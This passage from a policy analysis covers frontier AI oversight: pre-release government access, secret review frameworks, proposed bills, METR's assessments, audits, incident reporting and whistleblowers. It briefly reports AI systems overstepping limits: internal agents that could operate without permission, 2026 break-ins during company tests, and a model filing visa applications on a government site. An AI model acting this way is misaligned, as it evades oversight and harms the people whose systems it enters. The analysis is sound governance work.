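To ask good questions, the office needs people who follow the field closely. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also recommended a separate team to track developments at the frontier, because the existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that no one was assigned to do this.

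## Government access to models shortly before release

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model by law. US federal officials have no such general power, but they now test some of the strongest models before customers get them, because the companies agree to it. This kind of arrangement is usually called *pre-release access*. The US version is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, less than a year and a half after he revoked Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported the order as a sharp change of position.

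### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. One was to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

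The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The NSA's test can catch a model that is good at hacking but falls below a compute threshold. However, the test's own threshold is secret, so companies can't check their models against it, as they could with a FLOP threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask.

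The label also depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon or automate most of a company's research would not be covered unless it also passed the cyber threshold. Hacking was the obvious danger in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the next unexpected danger may come from a different ability.

### When the 30 days begin

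The order sets the 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than general release. News reports, including Cameron's, usually describe the 30 days as coming before release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and opened it to chosen companies on 7 April 2026, so the 30 days would have started on 8 March. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, so under this rule they would have used it for 12 days before any official saw it.

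The result changes if early access for customers counts as the release. Some customers were testing Mythos Preview by 26 March. If they were "trusted partners", a full 30-day period would have started no later than 24 February, the day staff first got the model. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, which would have moved the start back to 7 January.

| Access period | Release that counts | Access could begin | Internal use before access |
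|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | to chosen companies, 7 April | 8 March | 12 days |
| 30 days | to early-access customers, by 26 March | by 24 February | none |
| 30 days | general release | never | all of it |
| 90 days (earlier draft) | to chosen companies, 7 April | 7 January | none |

The 90-day version would have given officials a model that was probably still in training, 48 days before Anthropic's own staff could use it. Officials would have been warned earlier but would have had to repeat many of their tests on the finished model. A 30-day period avoids most of this repetition but misses more of the internal use.

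More generally, suppose a company uses a model internally for *W* days before releasing it to partners and gives the government access for the last *A* of those days. The internal use that officials miss is

unseen days = max(0, *W* − *A*)

If officials get the full 30 days of access before release, they miss nothing when a company releases a model after four weeks, but they miss the first 150 days when it waits six months. Quarterly reports under state law limit the delay for models held that long, but can come too late for models released quickly. An authority that received both would learn of a model like Mythos Preview within 12 days and of any model within 91 days. No authority receives both, because California's reports go to its emergency office and access under the order goes to federal agencies. The order also allows "up to" 30 days of access, so a company could comply by giving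 officials only two days.

A model that the company never releases doesn't trigger access. The company could still ask whether the model is covered, since that step applies to models under development, and officials would then presumably need test results or access to answer. But a company with no plans to release a model has little reason to ask, because being covered would bring only government attention and perhaps some help protecting the weights.

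The order has no rule for cancelled releases. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a 30-day period could already have begun by then. Officials might keep testing the model, or they might lose access to it even though OpenAI's staff could go on using it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the test and its threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to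 everyone".

In August, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would get it an answer before the case ends.

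A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had previewed it for selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this favours the largest companies, since the others can't prepare for rules they have not seen. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and no official version appears to have come out since.

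There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A company that knew the questions could train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Neither reason applies to the procedure. Someone planning to attack a power grid would gain nothing from knowing how many days officials get to test a model, whether they receive a version without safeguards, or which office a company should call.

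Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, especially need to know the procedure. They can't withdraw the weights after publishing them, so testing before release matters more for these models than for those that stay on a company's own servers. But Allen describes the framework as a review of models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If that is right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order itself makes no such exception.

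### Whether release now needs approval

The order doesn't require approval. Under the last clause of its third section, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only that section, and a later provision preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers the same month. It told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which is probably the same measure.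 American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a strict licence could limit which of a company's own staff may use a model.

Several sources suggest that government review has become a condition of release in practice. In September a senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Allen writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

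This evidence is weaker than it looks. The official was explaining why American testers should go before foreign ones, and testing first does not imply a power to block a release. Allen's organisation is suing the government and has an interest in describing the review as a licence. Hashim and colleagues made their remark in passing and gave no example. There appears to be no public case of the government refusing to let a company release a model to American customers. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety standards.

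The administration also still calls its arrangements voluntary. In October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that it would include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the task force and six companies agreed in early December on deadlines for creating safety teams, setting internal standards and hiring outside auditors, but these pledges remain voluntary.

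At most, the evidence shows that a large American developer now needs to let the government review a powerful model, not that it needs formal approval. Refusing review would be a serious risk, since the government has already restricted one developer's exports and could do so again. That risk may be enough to make nearly all of the largest companies accept review.

Informal approval is a poor substitute for a law, both for companies and for the government. A company that the government unfairly delayed would have no published criteria to cite, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. An official who found a model dangerous would have little legal recourse if the company released it anyway, because export controls could keep the model from foreigners but not from domestic customers.

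### American testers before British ones

The same informal pressure affected Britain. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan reports that the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and made it available only to a set of American organisations. It promised to work with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

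The request follows from the order's wording. If the American government gets its 30 days before the company releases a model to "other trusted partners", and Britain's institute is one of those partners, the institute has to wait until the Americans finish. For a model with the same timeline as Mythos Preview, British testers would get access 42 days after the company's staff, compared with 12 days if both governments tested it at the same time. An arrangement that shortens the American authorities' lag can therefore lengthen everyone else's by up to 30 days, compared with parallel testing.

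There is a case for giving one government access first. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with access is another place the model or its findings could leak from. Most frontier developers outside China are also American and subject to American law. But these flaws rarely affect only one country. Hospitals in Ohio and Yorkshire may run the same software, so a British tester who finds a flaw in it helps both.

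Britain's institute is also unusually good at testing frontier models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. By shutting it out, the American government would have lost a useful second opinion when its own testing programme was less than two months old.

The administration apparently changed its mind within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the Telegraph, says that American developers can again share models with the British institute before release. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this. The institute's position is still fragile because it has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the companies'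 goodwill, and since the September episode it has also depended on the White House's.

### How secret review affects the two lags

Pre-release access can shorten the regulator's lag without shortening the public's. The table gives four scenarios for a model that its developer's staff used for 42 days before the announcement. It measures both lags from the first day of internal use, although the company may have known something earlier.

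| Arrangement | Regulator's lag | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|
| No access before the announcement | 42 days | 42 days |
| 30 days of access, kept secret | 12 days | 42 days |
| 30 days of access, with a public warning when it begins | 12 days | 12 days |
| 30 days of access that begins only on day 42 and delays the announcement | 42 days | 72 days |

In the second row, officials learn of the model a month earlier and the public learns nothing new. In the last row, the company finishes its own preparations before it contacts the government, so the review adds a month to the public's lag without shortening the regulator's. The outcome depends on when the company contacts the government, and the order leaves that timing to the company.

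GPT-6 Astra nearly matched the third row. Its limited release was on 3 September 2026, so the 30-day mark fell on 4 August. OpenAI voluntarily issued a public warning about the model's cyber abilities on 7 August. Without that warning, the government's review would have gone ahead in the same way, and the public would have heard nothing until September.

Officials who find something alarming may be unable to warn the public themselves. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the company's secrets. The framework that determines whether these requirements include an exception for serious danger has not been published. The order also provides for limits on how the government may use the models. These limits matter because the NSA could use a model that excels at finding flaws to spy on others as well as to protect American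 systems.

A classified review may inform the NSA and a few White House offices while Congress and the states learn no more than the public does. In its September letter to the Senate, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Lawmakers were therefore writing rules for frontier models with less information than the agencies those rules would direct. California has no claim to the federal results either.

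Keeping the details secret for a few weeks is reasonable if defenders use the time to fix flaws. The order also created a clearinghouse, run with industry, to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the fixes. Publishing the flaws before anyone had fixed them would defeat its purpose. But once a model is released, the government could safely publish the date it got access, how long it had, what kind of version it tested and whether the company changed anything as a result. Outsiders could then tell whether the testing was careful or a formality.

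### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to replace voluntary access with law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ most in who tests the models and how early.

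Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the July bill of the same name, H.R. 9925, and Trahan cosponsored it. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. H.R. 9925 also tied coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development, which is useful for unreleased models because it would cover start-ups without sales, which California's revenue test misses. The bill's stated purpose, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, covered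 both the development and the deployment of frontier AI.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. The Act would settle whether approval is necessary, and both sides could argue over the law in court.

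The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three with support from both parties. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment", in the words of Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

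| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | independent organisations | independent organisations | government evaluators inside the company |
| Main control | government can block dangerous models | approval before release | government standards, with power to block release |
| Training | no limits described | no limits described | possible limits on development and on how fast capabilities grow |
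| Internal use | no test described | no test described | test beforehand |
| Release | power to block | approval beforehand | test beforehand |
| Stronger state laws | remain | remain | remain |

The entries on training and internal use for the first two bills follow the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, who describe no duty in either bill that clearly begins before release. An approval rule like MONITOR's would have guaranteed that somebody outside Anthropic examined Mythos Preview before 7 April, but staff could have used the model in the meantime without any outsider's agreement. The SAFE draft would have required a test before 24 February.

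A strict rule at release can also make the problem of internal use worse. If a company needs a licence to sell a model but not to use it in-house, it will keep some models in-house that it would otherwise have sold, because it still gets the research benefits and avoids the expense and delay of the licence. Keeping a dangerous model in-house does protect against misuse by customers, as MONITOR's sponsors could reasonably reply, but it does not address theft, dishonest employees or a model that misbehaves while it does research. A rule that covers both release and internal use, as the SAFE draft does, removes the incentive to hold models back.

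However, testing a model before internal use is hard. Anthropic's own check of Mythos Preview before wider staff use took only 24 hours. An outside team that needed three weeks would have stopped ordinary work on the model for that long. The problem is worse when staff use one snapshot after another during training, since a strict rule might require a new test every few days. A good argument for placing evaluators inside the company is that they could join its quick assessments and save longer tests for major changes. The law would still have to define internal deployment, and researchers don't agree on a definition.

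The SAFE draft also covers development, the stage before internal use. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or the inputs to their development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to measure, but limiting capabilities would require agreement on how to measure them. The candidate measures currently give doubling times from three to eight months.

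The draft's main weakness is its schedule, because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the rest. If the efficiency of AI-run experiments kept doubling every three months, the rate measured in *TasteVal*, it would grow 64-fold in that time. Even at the slower seven-month doubling rate for the length of software tasks, the growth would be about sixfold. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes these powers as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But inspectors who could find such a model would come much later, so for those 18 months the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary access, state reports, whistleblowers and the news.

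Companies are also trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous release. If the government already gets most of what it asks for through informal pressure, a weak law with clear limits could leave it with less. That is an argument for comparing any bill with current practice as well as current statutes.

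### Staff and time to test

Agencies need money and skilled staff to make use of access to models. The order directs agencies to build a classified test and review models but provides no new money, and its general provisions make everything "subject to the availability of appropriations". It expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. The NSA already has skilled hackers, secure buildings and experience handling secrets, so it is better prepared than most agencies for a review limited to cyber abilities. It has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model deceives its developer or could help with a biological weapon.

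CAISI would be the natural place for that broader work, but it lacks a firm legal basis. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised the centre by statute and funded it, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Without a statute, a later administration can shrink or close the centre as easily as this one can expand it, and companies may hesitate to share their most valuable secrets with an office that may not exist in two years.

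Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain's AI Security Institute attracts strong technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. Recruiting that well at the scale of the SAFE draft would be hard, because a team inside each developer needs far more people than one central office. Experts wanted 100 staff for the EU's AI safety unit, and that was for a central office alone.

Thirty days is a reasonable time for testing one model. The period from 8 March to 7 April 2026 contained 21 working days, just over the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. British testers have often had about a week or less. But if six companies each released a covered model every two months, and each gave the government 30 days, officials would have three models to test at a time, on average. Releases also tend to cluster as companies respond to each other, so the worst months would be considerably busier.

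The quality of access matters as much as its length. Testers need a helpful-only version of the model and enough computing power to let it work for a long time. The order provides for "access" and leaves everything else to the framework. A company could comply with the order by giving officials an ordinary account with a limit on requests, which would show them roughly what a paying customer sees.

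Fixing flaws usually takes longer than finding them. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days to fix a single flaw. A covered model might find hundreds in a week, in programs that thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities update slowly or not at all. Thirty days may be enough for the government to learn that its systems are vulnerable and repair the most important ones. It is too short for everyone else, which is presumably why the order has trusted partners receive the model next. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have been much closer to the usual repair time, but would have meant asking companies to hand over models they had not finished training.

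## Checks that do not rest on the company's own report

Officials reviewing a model under Executive Order 14409 know about it because its developer came to them. A law could let officials demand information instead, but Kwon and Casper explain why this power may be useless for a model that never leaves the company. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, judges whether the company complies, and enforces the rules if it doesn't. For an internal model, the first step requires facts such as the training compute, the model's abilities and what staff use it for, but the regulator has no right to demand those facts until it has completed that step.

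The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, would require developers to give materials to the Department of Energy only "on request". This duty would apply to companies that develop advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes a company that uses a model only for its own research. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the law with an internal model for years, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

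The bill has not become law. It was with the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2026, and there is no public sign that it has moved since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

Officials have less trouble identifying the companies than the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and officials know all their names. An official with the power to demand information could ask each lab every month for a list of the models its staff use. Officials would then largely know which models to ask about, but the list would still be the company's own account. To check it, the authority needs information from somebody else, such as an outside evaluator, an auditor, an employee or an inspector.

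### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the best test so far of whether outsiders can examine internal models. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

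METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which of their confidential facts METR could publish, and METR wrote a public report covering all of them. Because METR assessed companies instead of individual models, it didn't need to wait for a release and could repeat the exercise on a schedule. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for judging the risk of misbehaving AI than the usual assessment of one model at launch.

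METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have continued against a serious effort to stop them.

METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so the finding was already becoming outdated. At the rate measured in *TasteVal*, models would have become about 1.6 times as efficient at AI research in those 64 days. Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview during the window, and the company announced it six weeks before METR's report. The companies received their private reports earlier, but METR's account of the process doesn't mention a report to any government. A regulator that relied on this exercise would have learned the result on the same day as the public.

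METR had somewhat more independence this time than in some earlier evaluations, in which companies had the right to approve what it published. Here they could approve only the use of their own confidential information. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

A company could still leave without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. If a fifth company had joined and left, readers would not know. A company has the strongest reason to leave when its private report is bad, so the results describe the four companies that stayed but may not represent the industry.

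Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that this was a subjective decision. METR says that nothing else it left out was important to those conclusions, but readers have to trust it on this.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies to get access, and that this affected both its offer of a silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions don't show that they are wrong, but an authority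 with a legal right of access would not have to make such concessions.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report appears to have come out by early December. METR's October assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic covered only one company and one question. If the new exercise has the same exit rule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a missing company was never invited, refused to take part or dropped out.

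### Outside auditors by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They agreed to the deadline four weeks earlier, on 3 December, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force.

The deadline has no basis in law. It sets a date for keeping a promise made in September's voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

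The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it might argue that a company did this by publicly promising an audit and never holding one. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC's chairman would help lead the task force, but the FTC has given no public sign of planning such a suit.

It is also unclear whether the audits will cover internal models. The companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording neither includes nor excludes models that only staff use. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, partly to keep models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways". These controls would make little sense if they applied only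 to released models, because the known break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. But a company could probably still meet the auditing commitment by hiring an auditor who examined only its products.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The only review with a target date is by an independent committee of each company's own board, which the companies aim to convene by the end of January. The reported commitments don't require an auditor to send findings to the government. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

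Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, and must then do so every year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

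Illinois auditors check a company's "compliance". Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work. The law largely copies California's, which requires a company's safety framework to cover internal use, so auditors should have good grounds to ask about internal models. But a company that commits to very little in its framework can pass an audit without doing much.

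Annual audits are too infrequent to shorten the lag much. An auditor who visits once a year and looks only at the models in use that day would miss a model that staff use for 42 days before its announcement about 88% of the time (1 − 42/365). A good auditor would also examine records from the rest of the year, if the company kept them. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to log changes to their systems, test results and incidents in a form that outsiders can check. An auditor could then establish when staff first used a model, what permissions it had and whether the company's reports to the state were accurate. The authority would get this information late, but a company that expects somebody to check its reports has a reason to write them honestly.

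Audits can also vary greatly in quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the practice as rigorous verification by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that can withstand deception. It finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. The December deadline does not require a particular level of assurance, so two companies could both meet it with audits of very different depth.

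A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. METR depends on companies for access, and a commercial auditor would also depend on them for income. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with so few frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, but the government would need far more skilled staff than it has. As a compromise, the state could choose each company's auditor from an approved list and bill the company. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors, similar to such a list, and a framework for independent verification organisations (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

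### How quickly companies must report incidents

Incident reports also come from companies, but they are easier to check than reports on normal use because an incident may have a victim. Someone outside the company may learn of the incident first, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face. However, the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing.

California and New York both require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", but New York's deadline is much shorter. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different kinds of serious incident. The table applies each deadline to an incident that a company discovers on 24 July 2026, the day Anthropic identified the first three break-ins. New York's law was not yet in force on that date, so the New York dates are hypothetical.

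| Rule | Type of incident | Time to report | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 25 July |
| New York (RAISE Act) | other critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 27 July |
| California (SB 53) | other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 8 August |
| EU Code | serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 26 July |
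| EU Code | serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 29 July |
| EU Code | a person's death | 10 days | 3 August |
| EU Code | other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 8 August |

Anthropic publicly disclosed the incident on 30 July, well within California's deadline but a day after the EU Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach. An authority would have learned more from the Code's follow-up rules, which require a company to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If Anthropic had sent a first report on 29 July, an update would have been due by 26 August, two weeks before it publicly corrected its account of why the models had acted as they did.

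The Code's duty to report incidents also applies throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper interpret this to include models that are never released. If they are right, the AI Office would get some information about models for which it receives no Model Report. But the duty applies only to models that the AI Act covers.

California's narrow definition of an incident matters more than its long deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The House text of H.R. 9925, the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act, counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. A break-in that injured nobody could therefore qualify under the federal bill but not under California's law.

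All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, which can be long after it happened. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said its systems were not compromised (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department heard about the first application more than four months after the model submitted it. How much of that delay was the regulator's lag depends on when Anthropic noticed.

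The Super Intelligence Force responded the next day by telling all AI companies to report such incidents and fix them, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Large developers will probably take the directive seriously because they need the government's goodwill. But it created no new way to detect incidents, so a company that wanted to hide one would have less to fear.

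Even prompt and honest incident reports cover only failures. Kwon and Casper note that a regulator may hear about an accident without having seen any of the normal operations that led to it. The regulator then can't tell whether the accident was a freak event or the result of months of growing carelessness.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can see a company's normal operations. Kwon and Casper call whistleblower protections essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. An employee can tell an authority that an internal model exists, that a quarterly summary leaves something out, or that managers ignored a warning. Officials can then request information they might not otherwise have known to ask for.

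SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and to give those employees monthly updates on the company's response. It also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act. But covered employees are only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who works with an internal model every day and notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report that their company is breaking the law, but a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law.

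New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protections, according to Kwon and Casper. Illinois's law protects employees who raise safety concerns and creates confidential channels for them. Federal law still has no such rule for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that multiple whistleblower accounts that summer warranted a strong response, and they listed whistleblower protections among the further measures Congress should consider.

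A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate secrecy from retaliation. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

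The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff share, because an evaluator that receives secrets through unofficial channels could leak them, and companies might then stop giving evaluators access. But METR needs to talk frankly with a company's researchers to learn what the company's official answers leave out. If staff can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator, they will probably say less, even if OpenAI was within its rights in this case.

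SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak on the facts Korbak describes. The law protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A legislature could add approved outside evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Companies and evaluators could also agree in writing on which staff may talk to the evaluator and what they may discuss.

Whistleblowing has limits that better laws won't remove. An employee has to recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care, and accept a risk to their career. Colleagues and future employers may shun even someone the law fully protects. Most researchers also see only part of what a company does, and as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may be in a position to notice that something is wrong. An authority should therefore treat whistleblowers as a backup source of information.

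### Nuclear inspectors

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site with live monitoring data, so they don't have to wait for the operator to report a problem or for an employee to complain. The commission also knows about every reactor before it starts, because nobody may operate one without a licence.

The closest equivalent to nuclear inspectors in AI has been METR's work at Anthropic. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company with access to internal systems, testing how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents. A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the project, and the company was free to refuse it. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would have legal backing, which would make them more like nuclear inspectors.

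Inspecting frontier AI developers would be harder than inspecting nuclear power plants, even though the United States has more than 50 plants and only a handful of developers. Engineers know which temperatures and pressures are safe in a reactor, so an inspector can compare a reading with a limit. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the tests they have. An AI inspector would have to use much more judgement, and would often need the company's own experts to explain what was going on.

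A reactor also stays in one place and its design rarely changes, whereas a company can copy a model to another data centre, create ten variants of it or give it new permissions in one afternoon. An inspector in the office would see little of this without access to the company's logs and computing records. AI inspectors therefore need access to software at least as much as they need to be on site.

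### Drug trials

American drug law offers a way to involve the regulator before the dangerous step. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan and the results of earlier laboratory and animal studies. The trial can usually begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. During the trial, the company has 15 days to report any unexpected serious side effect that the drug may have caused, or seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening. The FDA thus learns about drugs years before they reach the market, and about some that never do.

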